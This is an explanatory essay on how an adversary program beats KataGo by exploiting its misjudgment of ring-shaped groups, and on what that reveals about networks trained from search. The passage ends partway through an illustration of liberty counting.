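# What adversarial positions against superhuman Go programs show about the knowledge of networks trained from search

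## How do Go programs like KataGo learn from their own search?

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. David Wu published it in 2019, and volunteers have since lent computers to its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring. Yet human amateurs, even beginners, can beat the adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that one can easily tell novices how to defend against the attack.

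KataGo learns strategy from its own search, without being taught it. A neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, a tree search uses those outputs to look ahead, and training then adjusts the network towards what the search found. A network trained from search, or distilled network, is one that learns its move probabilities through this kind of imitation. It might come to understand what winning at Go consists of, or it might learn something simpler that gives the same answers nearly all the time. Telling these apart requires a little knowledge of Go and a fair amount of detail about the training.

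### The Go one needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group, and an empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with exactly one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

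KataGo's training rules derive from a ten-line statement of the rules of Go by John Tromp and Bill Taylor. In *The game of Go*, they say that a stone stays on the board if a path of adjacent stones of its own colour leads to an empty point, whether that point is right beside the stone or on the far side of the board.

Most of what players call life and death follows from the order of events within a move. The player places a stone, then removes enemy groups without liberties, and then removes their own groups without liberties. So White may play on a point surrounded by Black if the move takes Black's last liberty. Suppose a black group encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. White would have to fill both to capture the group. But a white stone in either eye has no liberties, and it captures nothing because the other eye still gives the black group a liberty. White can therefore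 never fill the first eye, and the black group is alive. A group that cannot get two eyes, and has no other way out, is dead even while its stones are still on the board, because the opponent can capture it whenever they choose.

Sometimes two touching groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. In simple cases of this capturing race, players can tell who will win by counting each group's liberties. If both groups have four, whoever moves first wins, and if one has five and the other four, the side with five wins.

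*KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021) also defines a strict notion of life. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed every turn. David Benson's algorithm determines exactly which groups are pass-alive, and KataGo's code uses it in several places.

Sometimes Black can capture a single stone, but White could then capture straight back and restore the earlier position, and the two could repeat this forever. This situation is called a ko. The rules forbid the immediate recapture, so White has to play elsewhere first. The superko rule generalizes this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

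The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. With the komi of 6.5 that Wang and colleagues used, Black needs 184 of the 361 points to win if every point belongs to one player or the other. If White captures 40 black stones and keeps the ground, Black loses 40 points and White gains 40. Human players agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them, but a program's games are scored automatically. KataGo's usual version of this scoring first removes only enemy stones inside pass-alive groups, so any other dead stone counts for its owner unless the opponent captures it before the game ends.

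### One turn of the loop

KataGo's training method comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised the method into AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which builds on the same method.

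Go programs like KataGo are built around a neural network with two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Before training, the network's weights are random, so neither output is useful.

The program then plays games against itself. Before each move it grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is a playout. It begins at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

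$$\text{PUCT}(a) = V(a) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

$V(a)$ is the average evaluation of all the positions currently in the tree after move $a$, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(a)$ is the policy head's probability for $a$. $N(a)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $a$, and the sum under the square root runs over every candidate move $b$, giving the total number of playouts that have passed through this position. The constant $c_{\text{PUCT}}$, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of the second term. When a playout reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it once, and uses the new evaluation to update the averages along the path back to the start of the search.

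The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy head but few playouts so far. Suppose 100 playouts have gone through a position. Move A has a policy probability of 0.60 and 80 playouts, and move B has 0.10 and 4. The bonus is 0.08 for A and 0.22 for B, so the next playout goes to B unless A's average value exceeds B's by more than 0.14. A move with a policy probability of 0.001 and no playouts gets a bonus of 0.011. KataGo also rates untried moves up to 0.2 below the position they start from, so the search will normally take a very long time to give such a move its first playout.

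After a set number of playouts, the program stops searching and plays a move, choosing in proportion to how many playouts each candidate received. Those proportions, written $\pi$, are the result of the search. They usually differ from the policy head's initial probabilities, because some moves it rated highly led to bad positions a few turns later.

When the game is over, the rules give a winner. Each recorded position then goes into a store of training examples together with two labels. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) sets it out, an example is a triple: the position, the search's distribution over moves at that position, and the final result of the game it came from. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the AlphaZero loss, small:

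$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result for the player to move (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and $v$ is the value head's prediction of it. $\mathbf{p}$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ are the move probabilities from the policy head and the search, respectively. The middle term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the matching policy probability and adds up the products. The last term, where $c$ is a small constant and $\theta$ is all the network's weights, discourages large weights to guard against overfitting.

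For example, if the value head gives +0.9 to a player who goes on to lose, the first term is 3.61, compared with 0.01 if it had given −0.9. If the search puts 70% of its playouts on a move that the policy head gave a 10% probability, that move contributes 1.61 to the middle term. Raising the policy probability to 70% reduces the contribution to 0.25.

The loop then repeats with the new weights. The policy head now produces in one evaluation roughly what the old network needed hundreds to find, so the next search starts from better guesses and looks further ahead. AlphaZero ran 800 playouts a move and played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. KataGo's first main run played 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. The 2022 network, which Wang and colleagues attacked, was trained on about 57 million games.

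The policy head can learn from the search only where the search's move preferences differ from its own. Wu points out that when the value head's estimate $V$ is the same for all moves, playouts end up roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities $P$, so the training target is roughly what the policy head already predicts. Wu also reports that with few playouts the search seldom moves far from the policy head's prediction, and the policy then improves slowly. Much of the policy's improvement therefore depends on the value head, which learns only from game results.

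### What KataGo adds

Much of Wu's paper is about learning more from the same amount of computation. KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and keeps only the deep searches as training examples. The quick searches let it finish more games, because each game yields only one result for training the value head. During the main run, the deep searches grew from 600 positions to 1,000 and the quick ones from 100 to 200. Later training by volunteers raised these to 1,500 and 250. To find moves that the policy head has overlooked, the program adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each deep search and forces a minimum number of playouts on every move it has tried. It then subtracts those forced playouts from the training target, unless the move proved good.

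KataGo's loss has the same form as AlphaZero's. It treats the result as a win or a loss, takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the value head gave to the actual result, and weights this by 1.5. KataGo also trains an ownership head to predict which player will hold each point of the board at the end, a score head to predict the final margin, and an output to predict the opponent's reply. Wu's reason is that the result alone doesn't show where a mistake was. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership labels correct its prediction for that corner and leave the rest alone. In a comparison run without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. According to Wang and colleagues, the ownership and opponent-reply outputs only speed up training and aren't used to choose moves.

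KataGo's other addition is to the network's input. AlphaZero's Go network receives only the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to move. KataGo's receives 18 yes-or-no maps of the board and ten other numbers. Hand-written code computes some of these inputs from the rules.

| Input | What the code marks |
|---|---|
| Liberties | Stones whose group has exactly one, exactly two or exactly three liberties |
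| Ladders | Stones that the opponent can capture by a forced run of ataris, now and one and two turns ago; moves that start such a capture |
| Ko and superko | Points where a move would be illegal repetition |
| Pass-alive area | Points that are unconditionally safe for either player |
| Rules | Komi, the ko rule in force, whether self-capture is legal |

A ladder is a chase in which every escaping move is met by another atari, often right across the board. Ladders are hard for networks to read, so KataGo's code works them out in advance. The network also receives maps that mark groups with one, two or three liberties. A group with four liberties and a group with fourteen look the same on these maps, so the network has to work out the difference from the raw stones. For groups with three or fewer, the network is given the count whether or not the group forms a ring, though the count alone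 doesn't determine whether the group will live.

Judging by Wu's comparison runs, KataGo's skill does not depend much on these aids. With the special inputs and two small shortcuts for ending games removed, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same level. AlphaZero used none of them.

The network is convolutional, which means each layer computes a point's new values from those of nearby points, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Wu added layers that pool information from the whole board, because a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another.

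### How much search makes it superhuman?

The standard measure of how much the program searches is visits, the number of positions the tree search examines before a move. With one visit, the network plays without search. (Each playout adds one position, so the numbers of playouts and visits are nearly equal.) The same network can be beatable or far stronger than any human depending on the number of visits, so results against KataGo mean little unless that number is reported.

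The estimates below use Elo ratings on the scale of a public ranking of professionals. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning roughly nine games in ten. The figures for the later networks, which had trained on ring-shaped positions, come from the longer 2024 version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* by Tseng and colleagues.

| Player | Visits | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 1 | 2738 |
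| 2022 network | 8 | 3063 |
| 2022 network | 512 | 4500 |
| December 2023 network | 64 | 3951 |
| May 2024 network | 64 | 3967 |
| Highest human rating on record, May 2024 | – | 3877 |

Without search, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional. With eight visits it would rank among the top 500 players in the world, and beyond about 128 it is superhuman. Each doubling of the visits adds about the same amount of strength. KataGo's later training searches used 250 and 1,500 visits, both well above 128, so by 2022 it was learning from games better than any human's.

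Wang and colleagues estimated these ratings through a chain of comparisons. They began with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and worked down to KataGo through matches between programs. The method assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. The adversary violates this assumption, since it beats KataGo and loses to amateurs. The estimate still seems sound enough for opponents who are trying to play good Go. A slightly earlier network, playing without search on a public Go server, ranked about level with a top-100 European player, which provides an independent check.

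### Where the object of the game comes in

The object of Go is to finish with more points than the opponent. It reaches the program by three routes.

The search itself uses the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses inside the tree to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. KataGo does the same. When a line in its tree reaches a finished game, the actual result replaces the value head's estimate. That result is exact and comes from code that needed no training. But a game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, and a tree of a thousand positions grown from the middle of a game will hardly ever reach the end, so nearly all the numbers in $V(a)$ come from the network. In such a tree, all the rules reliably do is keep the board correct. If a line of play captures a group, the program removes the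 stones before the network evaluates the position.

The label $z$, the result of the game, is also exact, because a program computes it by applying the scoring rules to the final board. But it carries little information, since every position in a game gets the same result. It also records who won when KataGo played both sides, and the result might differ against another opponent. KataGo's training varies the komi and other rules from game to game and gives them to the network as inputs. The same final board can therefore be a win in one game and a loss in another, so the value head can predict the label well only if its output takes the komi into account.

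The last route is through the network's weights, which hold whatever they have absorbed from the other two. The policy head never trains directly on game results. It learns to imitate the search, which relies on the value head, which learns to predict results, so the policy head learns about winning only indirectly. With search switched off, the program has only its weights and some hand-coded inputs, which supply a few facts that follow from the rules, such as which stones are in atari, but not who is ahead. Running the network at one visit is therefore the clearest way to test what it learned in training, because a program that searches always combines trained judgment with exact rules.

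### Three readings of what the weights hold

A network's superb play in ordinary Go games doesn't show what kind of knowledge it has, so it makes sense to test it on unusual positions and look at its mistakes. Similarly, three pupils might get the same excellent mark in arithmetic when one understands how numbers work, another uses a subtraction method that fails only when it has to borrow across a zero, and the third has memorised a huge number of sums. An ordinary test would not distinguish them, but their mistakes on unusual questions could.

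On the objective reading, the network works out from the rules who will win, in unfamiliar positions as well as familiar ones. It can still make mistakes, since Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, perfect play is out of reach, and even a player who understands the game completely will misread a complicated fight. But its mistakes should depend on how hard a position is to work out, so a rare position that is easy to work out should cause no more trouble than a common one. Changing one stone should change the evaluation if it changes who is winning, and otherwise leave it about the same. Extra training on an unusual shape should correct few mistakes, and any improvement should carry over to other shapes.

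On the approximate-procedure reading, the network runs a general computation that is right for most shapes and wrong for some. The mistakes should then share a cause in the structure of the position and appear wherever that structure does, in any corner of the board, with either colour, at various sizes, and even when the rest of the position is ordinary. Rarity matters only indirectly, because training does little to remove a flaw that seldom loses a game. Changing one stone so that the structure breaks should restore the correct judgment, while changes elsewhere should have little effect. If extra training fixes the procedure itself, the fix should also work on variants the network has never seen. Tseng and colleagues suggest something like this when they write that self-play may have left the networks with a way of assessing groups that fails on cyclic ones, meaning large groups that loop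 round and connect to themselves.

On the pattern reading, the network stores judgments tied to shapes that were common in its training games. It has enough of these judgments, and blends them well enough, to cover almost everything that comes up between strong players. If so, it should make more mistakes in unfamiliar positions, including some that a beginner would find trivial, and its mistakes in different kinds of rare positions should be unrelated. Moving a stone that has no bearing on the result could also make the position unfamiliar and the evaluation wrong. Extra training should correct the network's judgments of the shapes in the new examples and their close variants, but the network should do as badly as before on a slightly different version of the same problem.

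The last two readings have no sharp boundary between them, because a stored judgment can cover a wide enough family of shapes to resemble a procedure, and a procedure can have so many exceptions that it resembles a list. Different readings could also fit different parts of the network. The weights might hold a sound method for counting the final score but something much cruder for deciding which groups are alive.

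## How does the cyclic attack beat KataGo?

Distinguishing the three interpretations requires positions that rarely arise in KataGo's own games and that it evaluates badly. Wang and colleagues found a class of such positions by training a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo and then studying how it won.

### Training against a fixed victim

Unlike KataGo, which learns by playing itself, the adversary learns by playing the victim, a copy of KataGo whose weights never change. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The rest of the training is like KataGo's, except that the examples come only from the adversary's turns, since examples from the victim's turns would teach the adversary to play like KataGo.

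On the board, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any player. Its one advantage is that it can query the victim's network on any position and see the outputs, though it has no access to the weights. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) calls this a conservative assumption, because anyone can query a publicly available Go program.

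The adversary started with random weights and a much smaller network than the victim's, which takes about a fiftieth of the compute to run. Copying the victim's weights would have broken the rule about access, and might have produced a slightly better KataGo instead of a program that looks for KataGo's mistakes. A random network loses practically every game against a strong opponent, so it learns almost nothing from the win-or-loss label. The adversary can still learn something about Go from those games because it also has KataGo's extra outputs, such as the ownership head.

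### A search that uses the victim's own replies

An ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searching program does. That is correct when KataGo plays itself, but it would handicap the adversary. If a trap has a refutation, the search predicts that the opponent will find it and therefore rejects the trap.

Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search so that the victim's network supplies the victim's moves. Suppose the adversary is considering a move that captures a large group unless the victim answers at one particular point, and the victim's policy head gives that answer a probability of 1%. Once an ordinary search found the saving answer, it would send most of its playouts there and rate the move a failure. In the adversarial search, the group dies in about 99 playouts out of 100. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the move averages about 0.98,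 so the adversary plays it.

On the adversary's own turns, the search uses the same PUCT rule as KataGo, with one change to the counting. Each position $x$ in the tree gets a weight:

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the adversary is to move, or the game is over}\\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move}\end{cases}$$

The playout counts and average values in the rule include only positions with weight 1. This suits the adversary's value head, which was trained only on positions where the adversary is to move.

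The method has three variants. A-MCTS-S, for "sample", draws the victim's replies from its policy head. When KataGo plays without search, it averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. A-MCTS-S++ does the same, which takes up to eight times as much computation. Both variants model the victim as playing without search, so they underestimate a victim that searches. A-MCTS-R, for "recursive", corrects this by running the victim's whole search at every point in the tree where the victim is to move. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need roughly 2.5 million evaluations to choose one move. The researchers trained the original cyclic adversary with A-MCTS-S, which takes the least computation.

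### Twenty-eight victims

Even with this search, a random network has no chance against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues arranged the victims in order of difficulty. The first eleven were networks from successive points in KataGo's training, ending with the 2022 network, and all played without search. The adversary then faced the 2022 network with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072 visits. It moved on to the next victim when its win rate passed 50%, or 75% from the two-visit stage onwards.

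An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so the researchers patched all 28 victims to prevent them from passing while they still had a legal move outside their own pass-alive territory. The patch makes KataGo only slightly weaker. The patched 2022 network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits.

Training the adversary took about 2,220 days of computation on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 2022 network had taken at least 15,880, so the adversary needed about 14% as much computation as the program it defeats. It played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but the later games took a lot of computation because the victims were searching deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched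 network at 4,096 visits.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur (6 dan), annotated a typical win for the project's web page *Game analysis*. The adversary, a version from slightly before the end of its training, plays White with 600 visits against the patched 2022 network, which plays Black with 1,600 visits, well into the superhuman range.

White, the attacker, plays badly from the start. By move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning as Black is above 90%, and a human in a high-level match would have a large advantage from the same position. At move 20 White starts building a small, compact group in one quarter of the board that by normal judgment is dead. Elsewhere White keeps to the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre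 that it often doesn't answer when White plays there.

Black's stones enclose the small white group and connect on its far side, forming a cyclic group, or ring. From move 74, White brings its "dead" stones back into play and, over more than a hundred moves, surrounds the ring from the outside in the top left of the board. Black can still save the ring by making two eyes, connecting it to another black group, or capturing some of the surrounding white stones. If Black does none of these, White can fill the ring's liberties one by one and capture it. White's inner group doesn't have to be alive, as long as it stays on the board until then.

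Black's last chance to save the ring came at move 189. Several straightforward moves would have saved it, and Black would still have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere and could no longer stop the capture. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

On the objective reading, KataGo's mistakes should depend on how hard a position is to work out. Pelrine judged that a near-beginner could have solved this position, so the mistake counts against that reading much more than one in a complicated fight would, especially since the victim was searching with 1,600 visits. But what is easy for a person is only a rough guide to what is easy to derive from the rules, since people may recognise an endangered ring at a glance without reading out the capture.

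The victim's estimates of its winning chances give little warning of the loss. In a typical loss, according to Wang and colleagues, it estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The estimates were more erratic in a second game on the same web page. With 4,096 visits, the unpatched network estimated its chances at 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, rose to 99% at move 268 and fell below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The players were fighting a ko at the time, which can change who is winning from one move to the next, so some of these swings may have been correct. The adversary's estimates over the same stretch were less confident and changed much more slowly.

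Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, the adversary had induced the victim to form a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but did not. Some of these errors occurred because A-MCTS-S++ took no account of the victim's search and so predicted that the victim would leave the ring undefended. A-MCTS-R finds the right move in these cases. In the other six games, the victim broke out of the encirclement. It may have detected the threat, but Pelrine notes that the moves also look like the ordinary tidying-up of a player with a big lead.

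### From shortages of liberties to rings

The adversary began using rings only after some training. Pelrine traced how its strategy developed by sampling games at about ten points in its training, five against each of four victims. In every game the adversary won, the victim had misjudged a decisive capture rather than simply playing too cautiously.

At first, the adversary beat only KataGo's earliest and weakest networks, and Pelrine could find no consistent plan in its wins. These networks seemed to have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position.

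After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the 2022 network without search. It typically lured the victim into building one very large group with few liberties, and surrounded it with kos and single stones of its own that the victim could have captured at any time. The victim's final mistake was often to fill one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, after which the adversary captured the whole group. The group was sometimes cyclic but more often not.

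This strategy worked less well against the earliest network in the sequence, even though that network is far weaker than the 2022 one. Pelrine's explanation is that the early network, like human beginners, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some happened to save the group. The strategy also failed almost completely against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits. In most of these games, the victim could save at least the key part of the group up to the move before the capture, so a modest search was enough to detect the danger.

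From about 270 million training steps onwards, most of the adversary's wins came from capturing rings. It still struggled against victims that searched, probably because the capture became unavoidable only a few moves before it happened. Shortly before 500 million steps, the adversary began to produce rings that were doomed many more moves ahead, and its win rate against searching victims rose. Training ended at 545 million steps.

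The team nearly missed the cyclic attack. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalled that after they patched the passing mistake, the adversary made so little progress that they considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had some idle processors, and a few days later its win rate rose sharply.

The final attack seems to rely on rings because search does not easily expose the network's errors about them. The adversary had already found some large groups, short of liberties and without a ring, that the network misjudges, but a few thousand visits were enough to correct those mistakes. An adversary that trains against increasingly deep search will tend to keep the errors that search is worst at correcting. So the final attack's use of rings doesn't show that they are the only shape the network gets wrong.

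### How often it wins

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, with 600 visits a move, against the 2022 network with and without the patch.

| Victim | Visits | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, patched | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| 2022 network | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 2022 network, patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

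The adversary does at least as well against the unpatched network, so it can't be relying on odd behaviour that the patch introduced. It also wins most of its games even when the victim has millions of visits.

The games are rarely close, because the adversary gives away most of the board to set up its trap and is left with almost nothing unless it captures an enormous group. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows the adversary beating the patched network at 4,096 visits, mostly by 108 to 134 points, and losing by 155.5 and 231.5.

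The attack also needs a large enough board. The adversary had trained on every size from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but against the 2022 network with 8,192 visits it won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12, which are also the sizes on which it builds rings.

Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching more may even have hurt. A strong Go program would normally gain a lot from the extra search, so the adversary's strength seems to lie in what its network has learned about the victim.

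Wang and colleagues tested four simple scripted opponents against KataGo, which played random legal moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral inwards from the edge, or a mirror image of KataGo's last move. None did well against the patched 2022 network, even when it played without search, although the mirror strategy won occasionally. These games must have been quite unlike anything in KataGo's training, and on the pattern reading it should make more mistakes in such positions. But the test is weak, because an opponent that plays at random falls so far behind that KataGo could misjudge a good deal and still win. The result does show that unusual play alone is not enough to beat the patched network reliably.

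### The beginner who beats the adversary

Tony Wang, the lead author and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won both games, by 65.5 points with White and 36.5 with Black, according to the project's *Human games* page. The researchers also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks count down from around 30 for beginners to 1 for a good club player. GnuGo, an old free program, ranks higher on the same server, at about 10 or 11 kyu.

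The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search modeled its human opponents as the 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have helped much, since the adversary does poorly even against some other KataGo networks.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for a non-transitive loop like this, as in rock-paper-scissors. A better Go player, trained with more computation than KataGo's developers used, would also beat KataGo, but its wins wouldn't reveal any particular flaw. The adversary plays badly for nearly the whole game and loses to novices, so its wins must come from KataGo's misjudgment of the large group rather than from general skill.

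The adversary is a clear exception to a pattern described by Czarnecki and others, who argued that in real games such as Go, loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become less common as players get better. Without such loops, KataGo's Elo rating would be a fair guide to how it does against almost anyone, but it is a very poor guide to the worst result that a determined opponent can force.

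### Do other programs make the same mistake?

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs that learned from self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. *Transfer* lists high search settings for both programs, up to 40,000 visits a move for Leela Zero and 80,000 playouts for ELF. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it regularly mispredicted its opponents' moves.

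These percentages are low, but a novice-level player should win none of these games. Tony Wang calculated, in an online discussion with Wu, who wrote KataGo, that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would have an Elo rating of about 3245 and rank among the top 250 in the world. The adversary beat both programs by capturing rings.

Leela Zero and ELF badly misjudged cyclic groups, just as KataGo did, even though the attack has low win rates against them. Wu, KataGo's author, found this by giving both programs test positions and looking directly at their networks' outputs. MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, made the same error. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a 2023 thread that the player RobertJasiek started on a Go forum, Wu dates these tests to around 2020 or 2021. He therefore knew of the weakness before the attack, but Wang and colleagues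 did not, and nobody had shown that an opponent could reliably bring such positions about.

A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player, convincingly explains why the adversary beats Leela Zero less often than KataGo, even though both networks misjudge the ring. Before the trap closes, the victim has many moves that are about equally good, and some of them would spoil the attack by accident. The adversary has learned which of these the 2022 KataGo network tends not to play, so it can leave those available. Leela Zero plays differently and is more likely to find a refutation by chance, even while its network misjudges the ring completely. The adversary also often blunders after reaching a winning position, because the victim it trained on rarely punished it. On this account, the 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero measures how well the adversary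 can steer an unfamiliar opponent into a ring. The test positions are better evidence of the networks' judgment.

Tony Wang pointed to a video in which two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudged cyclic test positions, but said the team had not yet confirmed this itself. A later project page, *Vision transformer*, lists both as vulnerable to cyclic attacks, along with Sai, another strong program.

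### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then played it without computer help. He beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits a move and a newer network that was probably at least as strong as the 2022 one. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

Pelrine played his longest series on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server and had no connection with the researchers. He won 14 of the 15 games. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

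His method begins with a small group that the program will try to surround. When the program has enclosed it, he surrounds the enclosing stones and makes their capture certain before the program defends them. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win over KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded KataGo's ring around it by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

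Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 extra stones at the start, the usual handicap for a weaker player, and won games in which it received three, five and nine. A top professional with nine extra stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent. The nine-stone game was harder to set up, because the program's stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted his inner group. By move 141 he had loosely surrounded the program's ring-shaped group, but the program could still easily have made the group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

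The same trap won these games even though the stones fell differently in each one and the opponents included networks trained on separate games of self-play. A person could describe it in a few sentences and make it work against all of them. A network that stored judgments about exact positions would be unlikely to fail so consistently, so the narrowest version of the pattern reading looks unlikely. A looser version is still possible, in which the network has a stored judgment about a broad family of shapes, such as that large connected groups in the middle of the board are safe. The approximate-procedure reading fits at least as well, since it predicts the same mistake wherever the ring appears.

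Other players soon repeated the attack. Gleave and colleagues mention wins over Sai and FineArt, and a contributor to RobertJasiek's thread reports that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, succeeded with it on another Go server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. According to the commenter who explained the low transfer rates, most people who try it get a ring to form less reliably than the adversary does, because they haven't memorised each program's habits. But once they have a won position, they are better at finishing the game because they close off the program's remaining ways out, which the adversary often leaves open.

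## Why do the networks misjudge cyclic groups?

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays close to 100% until just before it loses its ring. Wang and colleagues compared its estimates with the final results, using the same measure of error as KataGo's training: the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual result. For an estimate of 50%, the error is 0.69 whoever wins. For an estimate of 99%, it is 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if they lose.

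The researchers averaged this cost at each stage of the game for the adversary's wins against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits, its losses to that network, and ordinary self-play games. When the adversary won, the victim's cost stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. By then the adversary had probably captured the ring, since play can continue long after the capture.

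Some of this error would remain even if the victim judged every position perfectly. Until its last chance to save the ring, the victim is winning with best play, so a perfect judge would also put it far ahead, and that estimate would count as wrong once the victim blundered. The curves therefore overstate how wrong the network is early in the game. Its estimates after the ring is beyond saving are more telling, because they still put a win as almost certain. In a complicated fight one would expect an estimate somewhere in the middle, so an explanation has to cover why the network's estimate is so extreme as well as why it is wrong.

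### Counting by passing messages

Wu proposed the best-known explanation in a 2023 online discussion, where he posted as polytope. Each convolution in KataGo covers only a three-by-three block of points, so information about a stone travels one point further with each convolution. The layers that pool information from the whole board don't help much, because a summary of the board doesn't show which stones belong to which group. The network therefore needs dozens of small steps to add up the liberties of a long group, and because its layers share no weights, it has to learn each step separately.

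The simplest method would be to keep a running total in each direction along the group. In Wu's example, a stone has one empty point to its north. If it receives a count of 3 from the east, it passes 4 to the west, and if it receives a count of 1 from the west, it passes 2 to the east. No count passes between stones of opposite colours.

This works on any group without loops, even if it branches, because there is only one route between any two of its stones. In a ring, a count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. The network could prevent this only if each count also recorded where its liberties came from or which part of the ring it had already covered.

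### A ring of twenty stones

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real network. Number the stones of a group in order and let $\ell_i$ be the number of empty points next to stone $i$. To keep things simple, suppose that each empty point touches only one stone of the group. Let $R_i(t)$ be the count that has reached stone $i$ from behind after $t$ steps, starting from zero. At every step, each stone sends on its own liberties plus whatever arrived from behind:

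$$R_i(t+1) = \ell_{i-1} + R_{i-1}(t)$$

After $t$ steps, $R_i(t)$ is the sum of the liberties of the $t$ stones behind stone $i$. A second count, $L_i(t)$, comes from the other direction in the same way. The total at stone $i$ is

$$T_i(t) = \ell_i + R_i(t) + L_i(t)$$

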